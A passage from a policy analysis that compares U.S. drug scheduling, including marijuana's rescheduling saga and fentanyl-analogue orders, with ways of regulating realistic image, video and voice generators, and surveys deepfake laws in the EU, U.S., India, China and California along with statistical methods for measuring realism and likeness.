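Marks thinks the separation has collapsed because HHS often adopts the DEA's scientific findings instead of making its own. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO reported that the DEA's decision had matched HHS's position in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. Either agency could be deferring to the other, and Marks fears that HHS is deferring to the DEA. A similar arrangement for generative media, with one agency judging misuse and another judging the value to artists and patients, would need some way to tell which agency was deferring.

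### The closed supply chain

A drug in Schedules II to V may move only through what a House committee called "legitimate channels". Everyone who makes, distributes or dispenses it must register with the DEA. Manufacturers and distributors must also guard their stock, prevent diversion into the illegal market and run a system for spotting suspicious orders. For doctors and pharmacists with a state license, registration is close to a formality, though they must track their inventory.

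The DEA also caps production of Schedule II drugs, using quotas based on estimates of medical, scientific and industrial need. It must raise them if there is a shortage. Wosinska argues in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* that Congress should move this job to the FDA. Nearly all patients need a prescription to get a controlled drug, and a pharmacist may not refill one for a Schedule II drug. Anyone who handles a controlled drug outside these channels commits a crime.

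Two further rules deal with new drugs. The first, temporary scheduling, allows the Attorney General to place a drug in Schedule I after a faster, more limited inquiry when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*. The order lasts two years and can be extended for one more.

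The second rule, which Congress added in 1986, covers analogues, meaning close chemical relatives of drugs in Schedules I and II. Prosecutors can treat an unlisted analogue as a Schedule I drug if someone intends it for human consumption. Most courts require its chemical structure to be substantially similar to that of the listed drug. They also require that it have a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or that the seller claims or intends such an effect.

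### Why schedules suit misuse better than device classes

A device's class depends on the use its maker intends, but drug scheduling starts from what people will do with a drug, whatever the label says. Officials must judge how much people will want to abuse the drug and then decide who may have it. The same questions apply to product C when a stranger uploads someone else's photo.

A drug schedule also normally covers a substance no matter who makes it, so under a similar system a developer could not avoid controls on its voice cloner by pointing to rivals with equally capable ones.

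Lawrence and Pozen suggest that scheduling could be useful outside drug policy because it combines rules written by legislators with case-by-case decisions by an agency. For generative media, Congress might write several packages of safeguards, and an agency would assign each feature to one of them.

Drug schedules depend on a drug's potential for abuse and its accepted medical use, not just its potency. Fentanyl is many times more potent than heroin, but heroin is in Schedule I and fentanyl is in the less strict Schedule II because doctors use it. Marijuana, which is far less dangerous than either, spent more than half a century in Schedule I. If realism is the equivalent of potency, a more realistic model would get stricter controls only if its realism made it more attractive to abuse. Even then, a well-established legitimate use could keep it out of the strictest tier.

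### Applying the controls to a generator

Most parts of the drug system have a rough equivalent for a model that runs on its developer's servers.

| Drug control | Equivalent for a hosted generator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Developers register; users of risky features verify their identity | A verified user can still misuse the feature |
| Records and suspicious orders | Usage logs; alerts when an account clones many strangers | Logs expose private, lawful work |
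| Production quota | A cap on cloned faces or voices per account | One clone can say any number of sentences |
| Prescription | Permission from the person depicted, for a stated project | No profession plays the doctor's part |
| Temporary scheduling | Emergency suspension of a feature | No effect on copies outside the developer's control |
| Analogue rule | The same limits for modified versions with the same abilities | Similarity is hard to define |

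OpenAI's custom voice service already has several of these controls, and its limit of 20 voices per organization works a little like a quota. That limit would hinder someone who wanted to imitate a thousand local officials, but it wouldn't restrict how many recordings they could make in one president's voice.

Emergency suspension should work better for hosted software than for drugs. When the DEA bans a pill, people still have bottles of it at home. A developer can switch off face uploads for everyone within hours, although clips users have already made will keep circulating.

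The comparison is weakest where the drug system relies on scarcity. If thieves take 0.1% of a million pills from registered pharmacies, they have 1,000 pills, each of which can be used only once. Suppose instead that a developer gives a model's weights to 1,000 verified customers, each with an independent 0.1% chance of leaking them within a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and after a single leak anyone can copy the file for free. A closed supply chain can therefore control a model only if the developer keeps the weights and supplies only the output.

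Counting prompts also reveals less about misuse than counting doses does. Pharmacists and the DEA can learn something from quantity, since a small-town pharmacy that orders millions of opioid pills is probably supplying more than its own patients. But a film-maker may generate 1,000 clips to get one good scene, while a fraudster may need only one clip. To tell them apart, the developer has to check whose face is in the clip and what the person says, which is much more intrusive than counting.

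A doctor prescribing a drug can examine the patient, who usually bears most of the risk. With product C, most of the risk falls on the person in the photo, so that person's permission is a better safeguard than a professional's approval. A professional might still help in unusual cases, for instance by confirming that the voice in an old video belongs to a patient who can no longer speak.

### Scheduling products A, B and C

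To schedule these models, officials would have to replace the criterion of medical use with legitimate use in general, such as films, advertising, satire and speech for patients. They would also have to replace the criterion of dependence, because addiction to making videos is not the main danger. A sensible substitute would be how severely the person depicted is harmed and how hard the harm is to undo.

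| Product | Device class | Drug schedule | Controls that come with the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cartoons, no uploads | I, or II if it depends on a filter | Unscheduled | Ordinary consumer law |
| B: photorealistic video with sound, no uploads | II | IV | Registered developer; usage logs; alerts about suspicious accounts |
| C: anyone's face and voice from a photo and a short recording | III until a consent check proves reliable | II | Verified users; permission for each project; a cap on clones |

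Both systems put A at the bottom and C near the top, but not because C's clips look better than B's. Drug regulators also treat products with the same ingredient differently. For example, codeine alone is in Schedule II, but cough medicines with a small amount of it are in Schedule V.

If C's consent check turns out to work well, a device regulator could move C down a class, but a drug regulator would be less willing to do so. Morphine stays in Schedule II however well pharmacies guard it, because locks don't make it less attractive to abuse. The stricter approach has some merit for C, since a check that stops impostors this year may fail next year. But this approach would give developers less reason to build a better check, unless the rules rewarded them in some other way.

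The strictest schedule would suit an app that only makes fake nudes of real people, since it has no legitimate use. C doesn't belong there, because people who have lost their voices can benefit from it.

If B's video became more realistic, its schedule wouldn't change automatically. Officials would need evidence that people misused the new version more, or good reason to expect that they would. Adding face uploads would probably move B to Schedule II at once.

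### Marijuana's 55 years in Schedule I

These placements depend on what "abuse" and "accepted use" mean, and the Controlled Substances Act defines neither. *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026) shows how much this has mattered for marijuana, which Congress put in Schedule I in 1970. Campaigners first petitioned in 1972 to move it, and they lost after 22 years and four appeals court opinions.

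The DEA used a five-part test for accepted medical use, and a drug had to pass every part. The drug's chemistry had to be "known and reproducible". Marijuana's chemistry varies by strain, so the plant could not pass, however many doctors recommended it. The DEA also wanted randomized controlled trials of the kind that companies run to get FDA approval, which are very expensive. State laws didn't count, even though 40 states had legalized medical marijuana by June 2025. A generative model would have trouble meeting a similar reproducibility requirement, because the same prompt can produce a different picture each time.

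The DEA gave great weight to how many people used a drug on their own initiative, so it treated marijuana's popularity as evidence of a high potential for abuse. By that standard, any popular image generator would seem to have a high potential for abuse, because nearly everyone who uses one does so on their own initiative. Suppose A, the cartoon generator, makes 100 million pictures a month, of which 0.001% are abusive, and C makes 10,000 clips, of which 5% are abusive. A produces twice as many abusive items as C (1,000 versus 500), but C's rate of abuse is 5,000 times as high. For every abusive item, restricting A would affect about 100,000 harmless pictures, while restricting C would affect 19 harmless clips. The rate is therefore a better guide to who should have access, although the total still matters for deciding how much to spend on filters and help for victims.

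In 2023 HHS abandoned both DEA tests. It instead considered whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience using marijuana as medicine, and whether there was credible scientific support for at least one such use. This led the Attorney General to propose moving marijuana to Schedule III in May 2024. Kreit expects this disagreement between the agencies to force the DEA to give up its old approach, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

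The replacement isn't settled either. The FDA told GAO auditors that it never meant its two-part test to be the standard, according to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026). The same audit found that the FDA had never defined "potential for abuse" and that the DEA had no written procedures, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026).

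In April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) placed FDA-approved marijuana products and those covered by a state medical license in Schedule III. This was the first big change after half a century of argument over the Act's criteria, and it didn't depend on them. The department used its power to carry out drug treaties, which allows the Attorney General to skip the Act's usual findings and procedures.

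A hearing on all other marijuana began in June. A judge paused it in September to consider the GAO report, and the DEA had filed its final brief by November 9 (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*). There was still no final decision at the start of December, so marijuana outside the April order remained in Schedule I.

Businesses that qualify for Schedule III have also had problems. *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections* (Angell, 2026) reported that the DEA had approved more than 900 applicants in seven states but rejected others in at least six states and Washington, D.C. *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules* (Angell, 2026) reported that on November 25 a federal appeals court paused new restrictions that the DEA wanted to impose on these companies. *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working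 As Intended* (Jackson, 2026), an opinion piece from a cannabis consultancy, argues that all the DEA's rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug, but that cannabis isn't one. That objection would apply even more to generative models, since software is less like a pharmaceutical drug than cannabis is.

Marijuana's history shows the risk of putting a new feature in the strictest tier while waiting for evidence. Schedule I allows almost no use outside research, so a drug placed there has little chance to acquire an accepted use. If regulators had banned voice cloning in 2023, the doctors in Rhode Island could not have restored their patient's voice in 2024 without special permission, and supporters could have defended the ban by citing the lack of established medical uses. An expiry date would help because regulators would have to justify renewing a ban, rather than opponents having to petition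 for decades to lift it.

### Chemists who move faster than the list

Emergency orders can outlast their expiry dates. In 2018 the DEA issued a two-year emergency order covering a whole class of fentanyl-related chemicals. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026), it stayed in force for seven years because the class contained up to 24 million possible chemicals and officials could not evaluate them one at a time. Congress settled the matter with a new law in 2025. By comparison, OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 and closed it 26 months later, so even a two-year order that expired on time could last almost as long as a product.

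Officials can sometimes act before a drug spreads. On August 25, 2026, the DEA temporarily scheduled three synthetic substances related to kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects. One of them, MGM-16, was not yet on the market, according to Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* recounts that the DEA tried to schedule two of kratom's own compounds in 2016 but withdrew the plan after many people objected. A media regulator could likewise restrict a feature that researchers had demonstrated but no company had yet sold. Public comments would be a useful check on such a restriction, because there will usually be little early evidence of harm.

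Modified AI models are easier to make than modified drugs. A hobbyist can retrain an image model to imitate one actress without a laboratory, and Civitai's users shared so many such models that listing each one by name would be impractical. A rule for all models that can produce a recognizable private person from a photo would automatically cover new versions, much as the 2018 order covered a class of chemicals.

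The analogue rule's emphasis on structure would not suit these models well. Two image models can have different designs and produce equally convincing fakes, and a little retraining can restore a model's ability to make sexual images while barely changing nearly all of its weights. Regulators would do better to test what a modified version can do. They could keep the part of the rule about sellers' claims, which would cover an app advertised as able to undress anyone, even if its developer says the underlying model is harmless.

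### Would a better-designed schedule work?

Lawrence and Pozen want to keep scheduling but redesign it. They blame drug policy's failures on three of its features. The first is that bans tend to backfire when people keep wanting the drug. By the late 2000s, more than 20,000 Americans a year were dying of opioid overdoses. After officials restricted prescriptions, many users moved to heroin and then to fentanyl, and in 2023 nearly 80,000 people died. In a generally friendly reply, *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction*, Gillespie and Oliva caution that many other forces also contributed to the opioid crisis.

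People who want a funny video of a celebrity aren't addicted to it, so restrictions on generators should drive fewer people to illegal sources than drug bans do. But those sources may be free and a few clicks away. Lawrence and Pozen cite methaqualone, a sedative sold as Quaalude that became a club drug in the 1970s, as an example of a ban that worked. The DEA largely eliminated it, partly because safer sedatives such as Valium remained fairly easy to get. Developers can also offer safer substitutes. Someone who only needs a warm voice for an audiobook can use one that doesn't copy a real person's, so fewer honest customers will object to strict rules on cloning.

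The second problem Lawrence and Pozen identify is that drug companies have strong incentives to exploit their customers and influence their regulators. Much of the harm from opioids came from pills that Purdue Pharma and other companies promoted heavily and sold through approved channels. A registered developer that charges per clip has a similar reason not to investigate its best customers too closely. Usage logs are of limited value if nobody outside the company checks how it handles suspicious accounts.

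The third problem is that experts can't settle questions of value. Pharmacologists can estimate how often a drug causes an overdose, but not how much pleasure or freedom should count against that risk. Similarly, a test can measure how often B produces a fake speech by the president, but people who agree on the results may still want different rules because they value political satire differently.

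Lawrence and Pozen would therefore take scheduling decisions away from the DEA, give drug users and public health researchers a larger role in them, and restrict drug companies' lobbying and advertising. They would also add two schedules, one for harm reduction and one allowing non-medical sales under special controls. The non-medical schedule would suit generative media better than most existing ones, because people use these models mainly for work and entertainment, not medicine.

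Gillespie and Oliva support the project but want much more detail about how the reforms would work. They think Lawrence and Pozen overstate the DEA's expertise and pay too little attention to other agencies' authority over drugs. They also say the scheduling criteria have drifted further from medical science than Lawrence and Pozen admit. In 2013, doctors stopped using "dependence" as a criterion for diagnosing drug problems, because a patient can become physically dependent on a medicine without being addicted to it, but the word is still in the statute. A law that wrote today's measure of realism or abuse into the rules for image generators could become outdated in the same way, and probably much sooner.

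## Do laws already set stricter rules for more realistic output?

The European Union, the United States and India already have laws that treat realistic fake pictures or recordings more strictly than obvious fakes. These laws apply to individual pieces of output, so a model doesn't move into a stricter category when its output becomes more realistic, but more of what people make with it falls under the law. Other rules depend on the medium, on whether the output shows a real person, or on what it depicts.

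### Output that looks authentic

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rule based on appearance. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), the Act defines a "deep fake" as an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, recording or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and "would falsely appear to ...".

Under Article 50 of the Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must label it as artificial in a way that people can see or hear without special software. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Separately, developers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, whether or not the output could fool anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave developers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add these marks. Product A's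 cartoons therefore need a machine-readable mark but usually no visible label, whereas a convincing clip from product B needs both if a business publishes it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The Commission treats photorealism as evidence of a deep fake, but "not determinative" by itself. A picture of two real footballers outside something like a stadium counts as a deep fake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't, however sharp it is. Neither does a cartoon version of a historical photograph. Ordinary special effects in a film are usually exempt because audiences expect them, but a digital replica of a dead actor is not.

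The publisher must also consider who is likely to see the output. If the audience will probably include children or elderly people, output that would mislead only them may still count as a deep fake. The same clip could therefore be a deep fake on a children's channel but not in a newsletter for film editors.

The Commission reads "existing" very broadly, to include people and things that could plausibly exist, so an invented but photorealistic woman can be a deep fake. This is a surprising reading of the word, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts. But the reading fits the aim of preventing deception, because an invented eyewitness can mislead viewers as effectively as a fake of a real one.

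The disclosure duty is lighter for works that are evidently satirical or artistic. The maker must still disclose the deep fake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary duty applies.

The Act is more lenient with text. Publishers have to label AI-written text only if it informs the public about matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption doesn't cover deep fakes. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user needs no label under this rule, although chatbots generally have to disclose that they are AI. The persuasive conversations in Hackenburg's experiments would therefore require less disclosure than a fake podcast.

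India's 2026 rules on synthetic media also depend on appearance. The government announced them on February 10 as amendments to its rules for online intermediaries, and they took effect ten days later. They cover computer-generated or computer-altered audio and visual material that seems real and that viewers probably could not distinguish from a real person or event. Routine editing done in good faith is exempt. Services that let users make such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, attach lasting metadata. Large social media companies must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers.

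An earlier draft of India's rules would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of the image. The final version dropped this requirement, but it gives platforms only three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. Like the EU, India mainly responds to realism with labels. It doesn't require a developer to restrict access to a model because its images have become more realistic.

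### Fake intimate images in the United States

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes realism part of a crime. It prohibits knowingly publishing certain "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images of an identifiable person made with AI or any other technology. The image must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole. A crude AI image may therefore fail this test, even though a photograph expertly edited without AI can meet it.

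If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person didn't consent, that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image shows neither a matter of public concern nor something the person had voluntarily exposed in public. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor, the same as for publishing genuine intimate images. For threats to publish, however, Congress set lower maximums for forgeries than for genuine images, such as 18 months instead of two years when the image shows an adult.

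The words "viewed as a whole" could create a loophole, because someone might argue that a large "AI-generated" label makes an image distinguishable from a real one. The U.S. Senate has passed a bill, S. 1837, whose definition of a forgery closes this loophole by applying the same test of realism regardless of any label or the setting in which the image appears.

Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This part of the Act mentions an "intimate visual depiction" but not a digital forgery. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives two readings. Because Congress used both terms in the criminal part, a court might conclude that the removal duty covers only genuine images. But the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the duty covers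 fakes too.

On the second reading, platforms might have to remove fakes that are too crude to be covered by the crime. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, likewise notes that the removal system may reach a broader range of content. Removing crude fakes would help victims. But critics of the removal duty already worry that platforms will take down lawful images, and there would be more borderline cases without a realism test.

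The Act regulates people who publish images and platforms that host them. It doesn't require developers of image generators to add filters, and it doesn't criminalize making a forgery without publishing it or threatening to publish it.

### Why Congress chose "indistinguishable"

Congress had used the word before, after the government lost a case about computer-generated child sexual abuse images. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 prohibited any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaged in sexually explicit conduct, even if no child was involved in making it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) for violating the First Amendment. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case, the justices held that such "virtual" material was neither obscenity nor child pornography as earlier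 cases had defined them.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court had allowed states to ban child pornography because producing it involved abusing children. A wholly computer-generated image has no such victim. The 1996 wording could also cover films in which adult actors play teenagers.

One of the government's arguments did depend on realism. A 2003 U.S. Senate report recounts a 1996 finding that computer alterations could make it "virtually impossible" for prosecutors to prove that someone had used real children. As fakes become more realistic, a defendant with genuine abuse images can more easily claim that they came from a computer.

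The majority in *Ashcroft* rejected this argument, holding that the government can't ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. It also thought that if fake images were indistinguishable from real ones, they would drive the real ones from the market, because few producers would risk prison for abusing children when they could generate the images by computer.

Two justices were more open to a narrower ban. Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but suggested that the government might have stronger grounds for a ban if technology began to let guilty people escape conviction. On that view, the case for restricting fakes gets stronger as they become more realistic. Sandra Day O'Connor would have upheld the ban on computer-generated images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from".

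Congress took up similar wording. An early bill, described in *House Report 107-526*, proposed banning a "narrowly-defined subcategory of images". The PROTECT Act of 2003 then covered computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. The U.S. Code defines "indistinguishable" as "virtually indistinguishable", meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the image shows an actual child. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

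The new wording is much narrower, but it doesn't fully answer the Court's objection, because an image can look exactly like a photograph of a child even if no child was harmed to make it. Congress also added a separate offense for obscene images of child sexual abuse, including cartoons. That offense depends on what the image shows and whether it is obscene, regardless of how realistic it looks.

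An American law on image generators that restricts images because of what they depict may face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent. Those laws require a guilty state of mind, protect identifiable people and make exceptions for matters of public concern. The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions share these features, and the Act's test of realism narrows them further.

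### A real person's face or voice

The *Ashcroft* decision left alone the part of the 1996 law that covered images altered so that an identifiable child appears to engage in sexual conduct, for instance by putting a real child's face on an adult's body. The challengers hadn't contested this part, and the Court observed that such images affect the interests of real children. This part of the law requires that the child be recognizable and doesn't use the word "indistinguishable".

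Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to voices. It protects any voice, recorded or simulated, that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's. It also allows lawsuits against suppliers of software whose main purpose is to produce people's likenesses or voices without permission. Using a somewhat robotic clone could violate the law if listeners knew whose voice it was, though using a flawless voice that belongs to nobody would not.

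China has applied a likeness rule to developers since January 2023, under its regulations on "deep synthesis" (media that algorithms generate or edit). Providers of services that can edit faces, voices or other biometric information must prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. Developers of tools that generate or edit faces and voices must also carry out a security assessment or commission one. These rules would clearly cover Product C because of what it can do, even if its clips looked poor.

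China's consent rule only requires the provider to prompt the user about consent, so a pop-up message might satisfy it without stopping anyone willing to lie. OpenAI's custom voice service is stricter and requires a recording of the speaker giving permission.

### Rules for each medium

China also requires a conspicuous label on certain kinds of output if they could confuse the public. These include text that imitates a person's writing, synthetic or imitated voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes. The requirement therefore depends on both the type of output and whether people might mistake it for something else.

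Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 specify how to mark each medium, such as a spoken notice or sound signal for audio, and a visible notice on the opening frame and around the player for video. Files must also carry hidden metadata. Platforms have to check for this metadata, and if it is missing but they find other signs of AI, they must tell viewers that the content is suspected to be synthetic. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply one if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep records for at least six months.

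California's AI Transparency Act applies according to the type of media a system generates, regardless of how realistic the output looks. It covers systems that generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users, but it does not cover text. Developers must offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. They must also embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and give users the option of adding a visible one.

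California's legislature postponed the start of these duties from January to August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's. It also added duties for large platforms from 2027 and, from 2028, a requirement that camera makers let people embed a similar disclosure in genuine recordings.

The Californian law requires the same hidden mark on a cartoon as on a photorealistic video. This rule is easier to apply than the EU's definition of a deep fake, because nobody has to predict what an audience will believe. But the law's threshold of a million users has little to do with harm. A voice-cloning service with 50,000 customers would be exempt, even if many of them used it for fraud.

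### The EU ban on nudification

On December 2, 2026, the EU began to prohibit AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Unlike most of the laws above, the ban sets a minimum standard for a developer's safeguards. It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexual activity. Consent must be explicit and specific to the generation or manipulation.

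A developer breaks the ban by offering a system intended for making such material without consent. A developer also breaks it by offering a system without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it without "significant technical modification". Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and output, and detecting abuse. A general image generator is therefore legal if it has adequate safeguards, but an app designed to undress strangers in images is not.

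For adults, the ban does depend on realism, but realism means something different here than in the rule on deep fakes. The amending regulation's introductory notes say that the face, voice or body must appear in a "credible real-life manner". The setting can be absurd, and the body need not match the person's actual body, but the ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. Nobody has to be deceived, so the ban covers a realistic nude of an actress on the moon even if it is captioned as fake.

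The part of the ban that covers child sexual abuse material refers to a 2011 directive and does not itself use the word "realistic". The directive has several categories of such material. One is "realistic images" of a child, but another covers any material that visually depicts a child in sexually explicit conduct. An image therefore does not always have to be realistic to fall under this part of the ban.

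The adult ban covers a tool that edits an existing intimate photograph only if the tool exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the sexual activity. Just adjusting the contrast or changing the background doesn't count as manipulating the photograph.

The required safeguards can still become stricter over time, because the EU considers them adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. If one company builds a much better filter, others may have to catch up even if their own models haven't changed. The standard therefore rises as safeguards improve, not directly as output becomes more realistic. Tools intended to make sexual images of consenting people must also provide for the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent", and a ticked box would probably not be enough.

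Companies that break the EU ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). On December 3, a day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge enforcement, but sites built to make the banned images are unlikely to install safeguards voluntarily.

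### What each trigger misses

The table shows how four of these rules apply to invented examples. In these examples, someone used a large company's generator, the people shown didn't consent, and a business published the output and caused harm.

| Output | EU visible label | Take It Down crime | EU nudification ban | California hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic nude of a real adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
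| Recognizable cartoon nude of the same adult | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
| Photorealistic nude of an adult who doesn't exist | Yes, on the Commission's reading | No | No | Yes |
| Photorealistic clip of a real senator taking a bribe | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Private chatbot conversation accusing the senator of corruption | No | No | No | No |

The main weakness of a test based on authenticity is that it can miss images like the cartoon nude. Everyone at the woman's workplace may recognize her, yet only California's rule clearly applies, and a hidden mark doesn't help her. A harasser could choose a cartoon style to stay within the law. Extending the sexual image laws to every recognizable drawing would protect her but would also cover some political caricature, which is one reason legislators have been cautious.

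Rules based on likeness could cover the cartoon, but they miss fakes that don't show an identifiable person. The AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv misled a former ambassador without relying on anyone's likeness. Consent rules don't cover this kind of fake because there is nobody whose permission the maker could have sought.

Legal lists of media become outdated as products combine media. California's law covers combinations of the media it lists, including video with sound from a generator such as Gemini Omni Flash, but it leaves out text. If a company gives a persuasive chatbot a realistic talking face, it has to mark the video and audio, but not the same argument in typed messages. China's list includes some text, but its labelling instructions still depend on the service identifying which medium it is producing.

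Rules based on content cover only the harms that legislators had in mind. The nudification ban does not cover a fake arrest photo of a colleague, even if he loses his job because of it. The EU's labelling duty might not help him either, because it applies only to professional use, and the person who made the picture may be a coworker acting in a personal capacity.

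## Are the developers' rules specific enough to follow?

Legislators can leave the meaning of "indistinguishable" to judges, who apply it to one image at a time after somebody has complained. A developer's staff have to decide before release, for a model that may make millions of images. They need a rule precise enough that two of them, working separately, would reach the same decision. Such a rule has five parts:

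1. A measured property, such as how often people mistake the output for a genuine recording.
2. A threshold, the value of that property at which something has to change.
3. A required safeguard.
4. A standard for adequacy, meaning how well the safeguard must work.
5. A person or group who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguard meets the standard.

Product C, for example, animates anyone from a photo and a short recording. A complete rule might limit C to animating people who have recorded a consent phrase if viewers shown one of its clips next to a genuine one pick out the fake less than 60% of the time. The rule would also require that the consent check let through fewer than 1% of impostors and that a head of safety who doesn't report to the product team approve the release. These numbers are invented and open to argument, but an employee could follow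 the rule, and an outsider with the test results could tell whether the company had broken it.

OpenAI's statements about its image models are much less specific. In its cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI gave no measurement of the "heightened realism" it warned about. Readers therefore can't tell how much realism rose between April and September 2026, or how much further it would have to rise before OpenAI changed its safeguards.

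### Measuring realism

Researchers usually measure realism with a forced-choice test, in which people must answer even when unsure. In one version, each person sees or hears a single item and says whether it is real or synthetic. In the other, they get a real item and a synthetic one together and pick out the fake. Guessing scores 50% on average in both, as long as half the items in the first version are fake.

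A single-item test has to include genuine items, because a person who calls everything fake will catch every fake without being able to tell the difference. Researchers separate suspicion from skill with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of fakes that people call fake, F is the share of genuine items that they call fake, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If H is 60% and F is 40%, d′, which is z(H) − z(F), is about 0.5. Under the standard assumptions, people with that d′ would be right 60% of the time when judging single items, but 64% of the time when picking the fake from a pair. If a rule set the threshold at 62% without specifying which test to use, the same model could be above or below it depending on the test.

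In recent tests, people did only a little better than guessing at spotting fake still images and voices. Players of an online quiz that Microsoft researchers reported on in 2025 answered correctly about 62% of the time. Listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues, also in 2025, identified about 60% of voice clones. Viewers in experiments by Groh and colleagues scored higher on video, catching 72% to 83% of the newer fakes, depending on the soundtrack. But those fakes were made with software from 2024 or earlier, and newer video may well be harder to spot. The figures also can't be used to rank the three media, because the quiz score counts both real and fake images while the other percentages count only fakes.

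Sample size matters too. If viewers judge product B's photorealistic videos correctly 54% of the time, that figure is less certain when it is based on fewer judgements. For *n* independent judgements and a share *p* of correct answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Judgements | Correct | 95% interval | Excludes chance (50%)? |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 49% to 59% | No |
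| 1,000 | 54% | 51% to 57% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 51% | 50.02% to 51.98% | Yes, barely |

If "indistinguishable" means that a test failed to show people doing better than chance, B is indistinguishable after 400 judgements and distinguishable after 1,000, although its videos haven't changed. A developer could therefore avoid the stricter safeguards by collecting more judgements. With 10,000, it could avoid them even if people were wrong 49% of the time (last row).

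The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, which they rarely are. If 50 people each judge 20 clips, some will be better at it than others, so each person's answers will be correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.05, 1,000 judgements carry about as much information as 513 independent ones. The interval around 54% then widens to about 50–58%, with the lower end just below chance, so B again counts as indistinguishable.

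An average can also hide the most dangerous clips. If one clip in ten were an obvious fake that everybody caught, and viewers were right only 49% of the time about the rest, they would score 54% overall. A forger would throw away the obvious fake and use the other nine.

A better rule would require the stricter safeguards unless the whole interval lay above some meaningful level, such as 60%. A model whose fakes people spotted only 54% of the time would then need those safeguards however much it was tested. If people were right 65% of the time, about 400 independent judgements would be enough to put the whole interval above 60%. The rule would still have to specify the test conditions that affected accuracy in Kamali and colleagues' study, such as viewing time.

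### Measuring likeness

A clip can be obviously fake and still unmistakably show a particular person, so likeness needs its own measure. Researchers can ask people whether two clips have the same speaker, as Barrington and colleagues did, but software is cheaper and faster. A neural network trained to recognise voices or faces turns each sample into a list of numbers called an embedding. Samples from the same person should produce similar lists. A common score for two lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

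similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Whoever runs the software chooses a cut-off, and two samples that score above it count as the same person. Lowering the cut-off catches more imitations but also flags more strangers who happen to sound alike. Another network might give the same pair of voices a different score, so a rule that sets a cut-off, such as 0.7, also has to name the network and its version.

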